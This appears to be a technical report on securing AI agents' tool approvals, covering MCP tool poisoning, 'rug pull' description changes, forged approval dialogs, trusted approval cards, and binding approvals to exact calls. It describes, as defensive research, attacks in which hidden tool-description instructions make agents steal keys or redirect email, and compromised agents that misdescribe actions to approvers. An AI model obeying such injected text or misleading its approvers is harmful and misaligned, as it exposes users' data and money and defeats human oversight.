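Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Some servers run on another company's computers, and others run on the user's own, where the client starts them with a command from a settings file, like the one in the Kiro attack.

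The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments. The harness then puts these definitions into the model's context, and the model uses them to decide when and how to call a tool. A flour mill's server might send this definition:

`{"name": "place_order", "title": "Mill orders", "description": "Sends an order to the mill. Ask the user before ordering more than 500 kg.", "inputSchema": {...}}`

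The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the optional title as a name for display to people. If a client shows only the title "Mill orders", the user doesn't see the 500 kg rule that the model reads.

This can go wrong when the user connects the server or at any time afterwards.

| Mismatch | What the person saw | What the model read or the machine ran | Repair |
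|---|---|---|---|
| Partial display | "Mill orders" | The full description | Show the whole definition before approval |
| Changed description | The description at the time of approval | A different one that the server sent later | Compare the two and ask again |
| Changed start-up command | A harmless command | Another command under the same name | Tie the approval to the whole command |

Showing the full text does nothing about later changes, and asking again doesn't help if the new prompt also shows only a title.

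### Descriptions shown only in part

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for instructions that a server hides in a tool's description. The security company connected the coding agent Cursor to a server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description also contained unrelated instructions, which the model followed by reading private files, including login keys, and sending their contents to the server in an extra argument.

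Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its prompt showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input. The user therefore saw neither the instruction nor the stolen data.

In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's description changed how the agent used the trusted email tool, so messages went to the attacker's address whatever recipient the user named. The malicious tool never had to run. A user who checked the log would have seen only a call to the trusted tool, with the wrong recipient in its arguments.

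A company that sells security software for agents ran these demonstrations on one product and gave no success rates. They show that a hidden description can cause serious harm, but not how often it does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a milder use of hidden text, in which a description pushes the model to choose one tool over its competitors. A user would have little chance of noticing this.

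It is unclear how many clients show full descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) evaluated seven clients but did not count those that do. It found that five did not check descriptions for suspicious content before using them. It reports that Cline and Claude CLI display descriptions on their configuration pages during setup, but that important information becomes hard to see once the tools are in use.

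*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested eight ways for a malicious server to get harmful text to a model. All eight texts reached what a client would put into the model's context. In place of a human reviewer, a program removed invisible characters from each text and checked whether the harmful part remained. The harmful part disappeared only from the version written in Unicode tag characters.

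One in eight is a best case, because this simulated reviewer sees every word. A client that shows only a short name, as Cursor did in Invariant Labs' test, would also have hidden the instructions that Rashidi wrote in ordinary letters. Two of the eight were in the argument schema, including a default value that turned off a test program's protections. A user whose client shows descriptions but not schemas would see neither of them.

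A keyword filter cannot replace showing users the text. Rashidi's filter raised no false alarms on 25 ordinary descriptions but missed four of the eight harmful texts. The results were the same with three server libraries, but this adds little evidence because the servers all sent the same text to the same test client.

In Cursor 1.7.28 and earlier, a specially made installation link could also bypass the usual warning and hide the start-up command from a user who accepted the server, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025).

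### Cursor's approvals by name

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe a case in which the first approval could be entirely sound. The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, studied how Cursor handled MCP settings in projects that several people share:

1. Someone adds an entry to the project's settings that runs a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, gets an approval prompt and accepts.
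3. The first person replaces the command but keeps the entry's name.
4. Cursor runs the new command without asking when the colleague next updates or reopens the project.

Cursor stored the approval under the entry's name and did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed. The new command then ran every time the colleague opened the project.

The attacker needed one of two kinds of access beforehand, according to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*, which reproduces the advisory. One was permission to change a project branch that the victim uses and that contains a server the victim has already approved. The other was the ability to write files on the victim's computer. MITRE's official record rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs high privileges.

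Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention a fix, but the advisory lists 1.3 as the fixed version, and the researchers confirmed the fix in their tests. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt.

The repair covers the settings entry but not the program that the entry starts. If the entry's command runs the latest version of a package, the entry stays the same when the package's author publishes new code. Invariant Labs therefore recommends pinning the version of the server as well as its tool definitions.

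A server can also change its descriptions without altering the user's settings. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". In a demonstration that the NSA cites, a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use to access the user's WhatsApp messages. The NSA adds that users often don't learn about changes, harmful or not, to servers they already trust.

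### Pinning a definition

Clients can detect such changes by pinning, which means storing a digest of the approved definition and accepting only a definition with the same digest. As with a tool call, the client computes the digest from the canonical form. It could proceed as follows:

1. Show the full definition before approval, including the argument descriptions and default values, and mark any invisible characters.
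2. After approval, store the digest together with the text.
3. Compute the digest again every time the client loads the list of tools.
4. If the digests match, pass the definition to the model. If they differ, keep the tool out of the context and show the user what changed.
5. Ask again, and replace the stored digest only if the user approves.

Suppose that a bakery manager has approved the mill's definition. A month later the server sends the same name, title and schema, but one sentence of the description is different:

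```
  Sends an order to the mill.
- Ask the user before ordering more than 500 kg.
+ Orders of any size need no confirmation.
```

A client that stores only the name `place_order` would pass the new text to the model, which might then order two tonnes without asking. If the client pins the definition instead, it detects that the digests differ and shows the manager these lines. The mill's developer may have changed the sentence in good faith, perhaps because the mill now confirms large orders by phone. The manager can't tell the reason from the digests, but does get a chance to refuse the change.

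The client has to keep the old text because nobody can reconstruct it from a digest. With only the digest, the client could report a change but not show it. The client must also mark invisible characters when it shows the change. Otherwise, if the server added a sentence in tag characters, the digests would differ but the old and new descriptions would look identical on screen.

According to the specification, two servers may have the same name, so the client should identify each stored digest by the tool's name and something more reliable than the server's name, such as the server's address or full start-up command.

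Step 3 has to happen often. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state how long a client may reuse a tool list. The specification's example allows five minutes (300,000 milliseconds), so a client may fetch the list many times in a working day. Servers should also notify clients that have requested notice of changes, but a malicious server can withhold it.

The digest should cover the whole definition, including the parts the user doesn't see. A small open-source project listed on the directory site Glama tested several ways of computing the digest against eight kinds of change. A digest of only what the approval dialog had shown caught one kind, while a digest of the complete definition as the server sent it caught seven. However, in 120 calls to models from two vendors, most of the changes that a description-only digest misses had no effect on the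 model's behaviour. This is thin evidence from the project's own summary, but it suggests that many of these changes would mislead the user more than the model.

Even if every field of a tool's definition is pinned, the server can change what the tool does without changing the definition. It can also put instructions in the results it returns. One of Rashidi's eight texts, for example, was a false error message. Such text arrives only after the model calls the tool, so a digest of the definition can't cover it.

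### Signed definitions

A digest shows that a definition has changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, points out that MCP has no built-in way to verify a tool's origin. A malicious server can offer a tool that copies another's name, description, schema and stated provider, so neither the user nor the model can tell the two apart.

A publisher can sign each tool definition so that the client can check the signature. In the design by Assay, a small open-source project, the signature covers the canonical form of the name, description and schema, so changing any of them invalidates it. If someone other than the publisher had altered the mill's description, the client could reject it without involving the manager. The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, which would keep an attacker from resending an old signed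 message.

The client still needs a trustworthy way to learn which key belongs to the mill. A valid signature also doesn't show that a description is safe or visible. Rashidi notes that ETDI would not stop a properly registered tool from concealing instructions in its description. Assay's format leaves Unicode characters as they are, so a publisher could validly sign a sentence written in tag characters.

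### Asking again after harmless updates

Most updates are presumably harmless, but a client that pins tool definitions prompts the user to approve every one. If a developer uses ten servers and each changes a definition every two weeks, the developer gets 260 prompts a year, or about one per working day. After months of approving harmless changes such as spelling corrections, the developer may approve a harmful one without reading it.

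The canonical form prevents prompts when only the JSON formatting changes, but adding a space inside a description still causes one. A client can also combine all the changes from one server into a single prompt.

Another option is to sort the changes by importance. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and servers, compares each tool's schema with a stored baseline and rates the severity of any difference. This seems workable for schemas, where a program can recognise a new argument, but it is riskier for descriptions. The mill's change replaced a single sentence, and a rule that treated short edits as minor would have let it through.

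Clients could also accept signed updates from known publishers without asking the user. This would remove most approval prompts, but a dishonest publisher, or someone who stole the publisher's key, could then change a description freely. This approach makes more sense for a company's own servers than for one an employee found online.

In an organisation, a specialist can review each change once for everyone, an option that people who work alone don't have. *ADR-004*, a design document for another open-source project, MCP Hangar, describes plans for a list of permitted digests and a process for administrators to approve new ones. Employees would then see fewer prompts, and someone with time to read the differences would decide.

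### What the current specification says

The July 2026 specification and MCP's separate security guidance leave most of this to the client.

| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| Required | Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Before a one-click installation of a local server, show the exact start-up command in full and get explicit approval |
| Recommended | Make clear which tools the model can use. Ask the user to confirm operations. Notify subscribed clients when the tool list changes |
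| Left to the client | Whether to show full descriptions, store digests or ask again after a change |

Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The designers of the Model Context Protocol chose to call them hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A client that skipped approval for every tool labelled read-only would in effect let the server decide when to ask the user.

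The rule about start-up commands comes from Delimarsky's (2025) proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which applies only to new installations. If the colleague had installed the server with one click, the rule would have required an accurate prompt in step 2 of the Cursor attack, but it does not require another prompt when the command changes in step 3.

The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision also stated that applications must get explicit consent before invoking any tool. The NSA quotes the revision's statement that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles. Even if an application asked for consent before each call, the user wouldn't see a changed tool description unless the prompt displayed it.

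SEP-1766, a proposal to add digest pinning to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar. The list of changes for the July revision doesn't include it or any other rule about signing tool definitions or approving them again. MCP's maintainers plan the next release for 30 March 2027.

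## Approval prompts whose text the agent writes

A narrated prompt, which the agent writes itself, can misdescribe a particular call even if the user has read the tool's full description and the client has pinned that description.

Suppose the bakery manager asks an agent to order 1,250 kg of flour. The model produces a tool call, which the harness will run, and a sentence for the manager: "Ordering 1,250 kg of flour from the mill." If no software compares the two, the same sentence can accompany different calls. The model may have added a zero by mistake, so the call orders 12,500 kg. An instruction hidden in an email may have manipulated it into ordering from another supplier. Or the model may be dishonestly hiding an extra item that nobody requested. Reading the sentence more carefully wouldn't help the manager detect any of these problems, because the sentence is the same in each case.

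Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* describes how outside text can make a coding agent's approval dialog misleading. The security company reported the problems to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Anthropic classified the reports as informative and outside its threat model (the dangers it undertakes to defend against), and Microsoft said the behaviour did not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. These positions are hard to reconcile with the purpose of approval. Checkmarx quotes Google describing human approval as a final safeguard for when a prompt injection has succeeded, which is when the agent's description is least reliable.

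Moving the prompt to another device doesn't solve this. Kodathala and colleagues compare three designs:

| Design | Who writes the question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A question in the agent's chat | The agent | Anyone who can write in the chat, possibly including the agent |
| A narrated card on the user's phone | The agent | The user |
| A trusted card on the user's phone | Separate software, from the real call | The user |

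*Agents of Chaos* describes a case that shows the weakness of asking for approval in the chat. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the person who confirmed was the one who had requested the reset, not the agent's owner. An approval card written by the agent and shown on the owner's phone would have prevented that person from answering, but the owner would still have had to rely on the agent's description.

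### The blind-copy email

In Kodathala and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to the user's boss. The compromised agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls.

| | Narrated prompt | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Approval request" | Send to the boss and to a second address |
| Recipients | The boss | Both addresses, with a note that there are two |
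| Subject | "Weekly report" | "Weekly report" |
| Message text | Not shown | Shown |
| Agent's description | The main content of the prompt | In a separate box at the bottom, labelled untrusted |
| Decisions of 15 language models | All approved | All refused |

In both cases, the email would have gone to two people. Everything in the agent's description is true, since the report does go to the boss with that subject. The description misleads only by omitting the copy to the second person, so checking each statement would not reveal the problem.

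One of the models approved the narrated version because the action "matches the user's request exactly", but refused the card because of the extra recipient.

### How a trusted card displays a call

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a gateway on a separate computer receives each tool call, builds the card from it and later runs the stored call. The card follows these rules:

- Values appear in quotation marks with their type. Otherwise the logical value *true* and the word "true" would look the same, although a tool may treat them differently.
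- Characters outside a list of printable ones appear as visible codes with a warning. A control character therefore can't reorder an account number on the screen.
- A run of blank characters shrinks to a marker that gives their number. In one test, 3,000 blanks separated the harmless start of a value from a command to download and run a program. Without the marker, an approver on a phone would have had to scroll a long way to find it. The card also shortens long values, but it adds a warning and a button that shows the rest.
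- The labels are fixed. Argument names that the agent chose appear only in a section of their own, each after the prefix "arg." An argument named "Verified by client" therefore doesn't look like a statement from the gateway.
- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call, including any under an inconspicuous name such as "bcc". The gateway also checks whether each recipient is new to the user.
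- A warning appears when a call passes program code directly to software that will run it. The warning does not explain what the code does.
- The agent's explanation stays in a closed box labelled untrusted.

Different calls should also produce different cards. For two calls Δ₁ and Δ₂,

Δ₁ ≠ Δ₂ implies card(Δ₁) ≠ card(Δ₂)

If this fails, an approver can read the whole card correctly and still not know which of two actions will follow.

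A trusted card still contains text that the agent wrote, because the agent chose the values in the call. In one test, a payment moved 880.00 while its memo gave a net amount of 80.00. The card can show that the memo is part of the payment, but not that the memo is true. The card also states that the user asked for the action, but this is based only on the agent's claim, which the gateway can't verify.

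### Messages that MCP servers write

MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for input while handling a request. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires every request for input to include a readable message explaining why the server needs it. The server writes this message, so it has the same weakness as a narrated prompt.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the feature with MCP's own Python library. The library passed each message to the client unchanged.

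| Test | What the client received for display | What the server did |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible padding | 521 characters, including 400 blanks, 50 invisible fillers and a direction control | Sent the message only |
| Imitated labels | Text that looked like trusted payment details | Paid a different account |
| Two payments | Exactly the same request both times | Paid 10 to one account and 10,000 to another |

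The test used a simple client, so it doesn't show how real applications display such messages. An application could escape the invisible characters and label the whole message as coming from the server. That would fix the first case and make the second less convincing. It would not fix the third, because only the server, or a gateway between the server and the bank, has the payment details the client would need to build a card.

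The Model Context Protocol specification leaves most of the display to the client. The client must make clear which server is requesting information and let the user decline. It should also warn about suspicious web addresses, but the specification has no similar rule for invisible characters in the message. Servers must not use these forms to request passwords or payment credentials. They must instead send the user to a web page, and the client must first show the full address. The user can then check whose page it is, although the server still controls its contents.

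The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for connecting agents to client software, has adopted the same kind of form, with the agent asking the questions. If an application used this form to request approval for an action, the request would be a narrated prompt in a standard format.

Payment approval cards can have a related problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment permission to the payee's identification number, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses. Two payees can therefore look identical on the card. Showing the number as well would distinguish them, though few people would recognise it.

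### OpenClaw's approval card

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, builds the approval prompt for a command from the command itself. Kodathala and colleagues, who read the code but did not run the agent, use this prompt as a positive example. In version 2026.10.3, the prompt makes invisible characters visible, limits the length of the text and hides secrets such as passwords.

Earlier versions show that a prompt built from the real command can still mislead.

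| Affected versions | What the approver saw | What the computer ran | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.8 and earlier | Only an inner command, such as a version check | A different outer program that contained it | 2026.3.11 |
| Before 2026.5.18 | The harmless beginning of a very long command | The whole command | 2026.5.18 |

OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* describes the first flaw, which let an attacker who could place or choose a program on the computer get it to run after the operator approved the misleading text. The second flaw came from a length limit. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) explains that OpenClaw shortened the command on screen but kept the full text for execution. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53829*, the attacker had to be an authenticated user.

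A length limit helps against padding only if the prompt shows that text is missing and lets the approver open the rest. For very long commands, it might be safer to block approval until the approver has opened the full text.

### Results with simulated approvers

To measure how much a trusted card helps, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents in office work, travel, banking and team chat. They replayed 609 pairings of a user's task with one of 26 attacks. Just before the last important step, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the step the user expected.

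The experiment used two simulated approvers. One compares the displayed action with the user's task, and the other accepts the agent's description as true whenever the prompt contains one.

| Approver | Narrated card | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the action with the task | 54% of attacks succeed | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent | 54% | 54% | 5% |

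For the comparing approver, the 95% intervals are 42–65% with the narrated card and 0–11% with the trusted one. The remaining 3% were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them. The 3% is also a best case, because this approver is unrealistically good. It compares the whole card with the one the correct call would produce and never overlooks a difference.

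The trusted card helped the approver that believes the agent only after Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's explanation. If such an approver reads "send 5 to Alice" above a payment of 500 to an attacker, it approves the payment, and the digital signature on the 500 is valid.

A third simulated approver read only the prominent parts of the card and sometimes missed a difference. In a separate set of scripted attacks, forged descriptions always succeeded against it with a narrated card and succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with a trusted card. The trusted-card result depends on the assumed chance that the approver misses a detail, which ranged from 5% for a plainly different web host to 20% for a changed name in an email address.

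This approver also accepted more attacks when the card showed only part of the call. When the agent described its actions honestly, the approver accepted 20% of the AgentDojo attacks with a card limited to the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The limited card covers the same two details as European dynamic linking, so it hides an email's text and any additional recipient.

The device that displayed the card made almost no difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as one on a phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, none of the attacks took over the computer's display. A phone is still safer if malicious software might do so.

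A trusted card is also a weak defence against many requests in quick succession. When the agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session, the approver that sometimes misses details accepted at least one of them in every session without limits on how many requests could wait, and in 45–60% of sessions with limits.

### Results with language models as approvers

Some agents already send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in this role. They wrote 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked somewhat suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for.

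Each model received the user's original request and one approval prompt, with instructions to approve only what the user had asked for. The prompt was the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, or the card alone. Each model judged every version four times, which gave 6,120 decisions.

| | Agent's description | Trusted card with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
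| Range across models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model improved with the card. With the descriptions alone, even the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, missed nearly half of the attacks. A better model can't solve this by itself, because the description often contains no sign of the attack. In one pair of tests, a harmful and a harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver who saw only the descriptions could have told them apart.

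Detection varied widely by type of attack. When the models read the agent's descriptions, they never caught extra recipients, false accounts of the action or hidden padding, but they caught every case when they read the cards. They caught 96% of look-alike web addresses even without the card, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address. The lowest detection rate with the card was 88%, for plausible substitutions such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card displays such a number accurately, but the approver still has to compare it with the right one.

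Most refusals of harmless requests had an artificial cause. To avoid real content, the researchers had put text such as "<report placeholder>" where a message would normally be, and this text appeared on the card but not in the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, for example because the email did not contain the promised report. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The placeholder explains little of the improvement against attacks. Even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks.

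The 2% is based on only 11 harmless requests, all chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't measure how often a model would block a company's ordinary work. The placeholder problem could also occur in practice. If a card shows an attachment as an internal file code, a cautious approver may refuse a correct email.

Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. These models evidently relied on the facts in the card, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. However, Kodathala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more willing to approve forbidden actions. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on whether the approver can also see the real call.

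### Studies with people

Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show whether human approvers would use a trusted card as well as the language models did. A few other studies have examined people who supervise agents, but none of those described here compared a narrated prompt with a trusted card.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions involving things such as purchases, messages and private data, and seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second relied on a model's review. A third set rules to always allow, always ask about, or never allow each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

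The group with rules did worst, blocking a share of the excessive actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided each time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

The 35 members of the group with four rules each faced 245 excessive actions in total. About 60% of these therefore went ahead. The difference of 20.1 points implies that roughly 40% went ahead in the group that approved every action individually. Yan's prompts described the actions without recommending approval, so misleading text does not explain the result. Some participants may have found the extra actions useful, and nobody risked real money or data. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that people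 compare every detail with the original task, as the simulated approver does.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) studied deception more directly. Many of the 303 people in its experiments were susceptible to deception that reached them through an agent. It identified six ways their judgement failed, including focusing so narrowly on the task that they missed signs of danger. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. Listing all recipients in the prompt's title fits the second recommendation, because the approver doesn't have to search the arguments for a blind copy.

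Software professionals may not be much better protected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that they understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that how closely they watch depends on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. An agent that writes a confident description of a routine action could influence at least perceived risk and trust.

Frequent prompts make careful reading less likely. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. They compare this to browser security warnings, which users have been found to dismiss more than 90% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues simulated the effect by making approval more likely after each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway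 prompted for everything, 31% when it prompted only for amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never prompted. The ranking of these policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire, so the figures can't be used to decide how often to prompt.

It is also unclear whether people would read the agent's explanation as sceptically as the 15 models did. The explanation can be useful because a card shows what a call will do but not why the agent proposed it. Until someone tests this with people, the cautious choice is to keep the explanation closed, as Kodathala and colleagues do, or to leave it out for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

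## Checking that the approved call is the call that runs

An approver can read an accurate card and decide correctly, yet a different action can still run, because the call may pass through files, messages and several programs between approval and execution. Suppose the bakery manager approves a payment of €940 to the flour mill.

| What went wrong | What the manager approved | What ran | Repair |
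|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the saved call while it waited | €940 to the mill | €9,400 to the mill | Compare the call with the approved one just before running it |
| The agent sent the call again after the approval, with new arguments | €940 to the mill | €940 to another account | Run the stored call, not the new one |
| The approval stayed valid after its first use | One payment | Two payments | Mark the approval as used before running the call |
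| The approval named only the session or the payment tool | €940 to the mill | A further payment to someone else | Include every argument in the approval |

The second case can happen without an attacker, since a model that writes the call again may choose different arguments. In the last case, the harness has recorded that the manager approved something, but not which payment the manager saw. *Approval Laundering* sorts such failures by the part of the approval that no longer matches, such as the arguments, the session, or the agent that received the work.

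### Loopjacking

Kumar calls it "loopjacking" when a product uses a person's decision about one action to release a materially different one. Three of the four products in the study did this in at least one tested version. Two of those three had shown the approver the correct action.

In those two tests, one user could request a transfer but needed an administrator to approve it. The administrator reviewed a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The requester then changed it to 2,000 units for a different recipient, and the product carried out the changed transfer under the administrator's approval.

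The first product, AgentOS, runs agents built with the Agno framework. There the requester changed the call after the approval. AgentOS checked that the run had no approval still pending, then used the arguments that the requester sent with the instruction to continue. All seven releases that Kumar counted as vulnerable ran the changed transfer in five out of five attempts. In the second product, LangGraph's Agent Server, the requester replaced the stored call after the administrator had read it but before the administrator approved, so the approval applied to the replacement. This worked in 12 tested versions, but only with access rules that let the requester edit the shared run. When Kumar's rules forbade such edits, the approved transfer ran unchanged.

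OpenClaw 2026.2.23 showed the approver only part of a command. The next release compared the whole command with the displayed part and blocked the command if the two differed.

Kumar counted a release only if the requester could not get the changed transfer to run without an approval. This excluded Agno 2.5.5, which ran the transfer without one, so there was no approval decision to hijack.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also saves a waiting run and restores it later, but it keeps a separate record of the approved call. When Kumar changed the call in the saved file, the resumed run stopped with an error in all six attempts. Pausing and resuming is safe if the software compares the complete call with the approved one. Comparing only the identification number would not have caught the change in LangGraph, because the replacement call kept the old number.

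One researcher ran all the tests and chose the products because they handle approvals differently. The results show that released software can fail in this way, but not how common such failures are.

### One email through a bound approval

The gateway that builds Kodathala and colleagues' trusted card also binds each approval to one call. Suppose an agent wants to send this email:

`{"to": "Boss@example.test", "subject": "Weekly report", "body": "Sales rose by 4%."}`

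1. **Canonical form.** The gateway puts the address in lower case and rejects any argument that the email tool doesn't define. It adds details such as the user, the session and an expiry time. The result is the record Δ.
2. **Digest.** The gateway computes *h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). Its policy requires approval for this email, so it stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. **Approval.** The user opens the gateway's page on a phone, reads the card and confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. The phone's passkey then signs a value *c* that contains *h*.
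4. **Verification.** The gateway checks the signature with the user's public key. It also checks that the signature was made for its own web address.
5. **Execution.** The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed", which only one request can do, and runs the stored Δ.

The signed value is

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*}))

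where the tag marks this kind of message, *id* is the reference number and *n* is a number used only once. The last item, *g*, is the digest of a permission for similar actions in future, and is empty here. Each item has its own name in the JSON object. If the gateway simply joined the values, the pair "12" and "3" would give the same text as "1" and "23", and one signature might fit two approvals.

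In step 5 the agent doesn't need to send the email's contents again. If it does, the gateway computes a new digest and compares it with *h*. Even if the only change is an added blind copy to another address, the digests differ, so the gateway reports a mismatch and sends nothing. If the agent presents the same reference number a second time, the gateway refuses because it has already used the approval.

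On a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the passkey's signature. These times are negligible compared with the time a person needs to read the card.

A user who sends the report every week can tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds a standing permission from the approved call and includes its digest as *g*. The permission can let an amount vary up to a cap and free text vary up to a maximum length, but recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses cannot change. It applies to one session and one tool, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses.

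Such standing permissions made an attack less likely to succeed with one simulated approver and more likely with another. In this attack, the agent tried to use a permission for status emails to email a new recipient. An approver that reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change let the email through 20% of the time without standing permissions and never with them. For an approver that often accepts cards unread, standing permissions raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered the later emails.

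### What the phone signs without showing

Because a passkey signs *c* without showing what it stands for, the user has to rely on the gateway's page. If two approvals are waiting, a dishonest page could show the card for the weekly report but send the phone the *c* for a large payment. When the user touched the fingerprint sensor, the phone would produce a valid signature for the payment.

The Bybit signers faced a similar problem with a falsified web page. Here the agent can't easily set up a fake page, because a passkey works only with the web address it was registered for and the gateway rejects the agent's own login on the approval pages. The risk is that someone who controls the gateway's page could falsify it. A hardware wallet with its own screen would remove most of this risk if it could show the signed data as readable text.

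### The audit of ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build agents. They ran tests on nine and only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms.

The researchers could measure binding in eight mechanisms. A mechanism failed if someone allowed to continue a paused run could change what ran after the approval. It partly passed if making that change required write access to the stored data.

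| Result | Mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| Passed | AutoGen's approval of code | It ran exactly the approved code |
| Passed | MCP's Python library | The arguments stayed on the server, out of the client's reach |
| Passed in part | Google ADK | It resisted five mismatched confirmations, but someone with access to the session store could change the arguments |
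| Failed | LangGraph | It ran whatever arguments the saved run contained |
| Failed | Agno | It did the same |
| Failed | Pydantic AI | It ran the arguments in a message history that the caller supplied |
| Failed | CrewAI's check before each call | A later piece of code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

Applications built on a runtime that fails this check aren't necessarily open to attack. An application can close several of these gaps by letting only a trusted service resume runs, and the researchers rated CrewAI's gap as low in severity. A pass means only that the approved call is the one that runs. MCP's library keeps the arguments unchanged, but the user may never have seen them, as the test with payments of 10 and 10,000 showed.

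Passing also did not guarantee that an approval could be used only once. In five mechanisms, including OpenAI's, restoring an earlier saved state of the run let the same approval run the call a second time. The approval had no one-time number or expiry of its own, so restoring the earlier state erased the record that it had been used.

The Agno failure persisted beyond the releases in Kumar's study. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they measured. By then Agno had fixed a related flaw that let the same call run twice when it was simply repeated. The audit doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The researchers wrote test procedures for these tools but did not run them.

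*ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the web publishing system TYPO3, describes an agent that compared digests in only one of its interfaces, leaving the rest unprotected. The agent could also run a destructive call even when it had failed to record who approved it.

### Bound and unbound approvals compared

To measure the effect of binding, Kodathala and colleagues built several approval methods into the same gateway. In the unbound method, the user's passkey approved a whole run or session. An agent could then replace the arguments after approval, or reuse an approval to make an $80 payment twice, for example, and both attacks succeeded every time. Both failed every time against the bound design.

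The unbound method also used a passkey on a separate phone, so strong proof of who approved the call did not stop the substitution. One-time codes, like those used to log in, also failed every time against changed arguments, because a code can authorize any call.

Results of 100% and 0% are unusual in security tests, but they follow from these designs. A gateway that compares digests refuses every changed call, however persuasive the attacker is, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

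### The assumptions behind the proof

Tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of, so Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack. The modelled agent can read every signature and everything the gateway returns, and it can send any message. Tamarin proved, for any number of sessions, that an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action beforehand. The proof needs three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when the researchers removed any one of them.

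| Assumption | Attack without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
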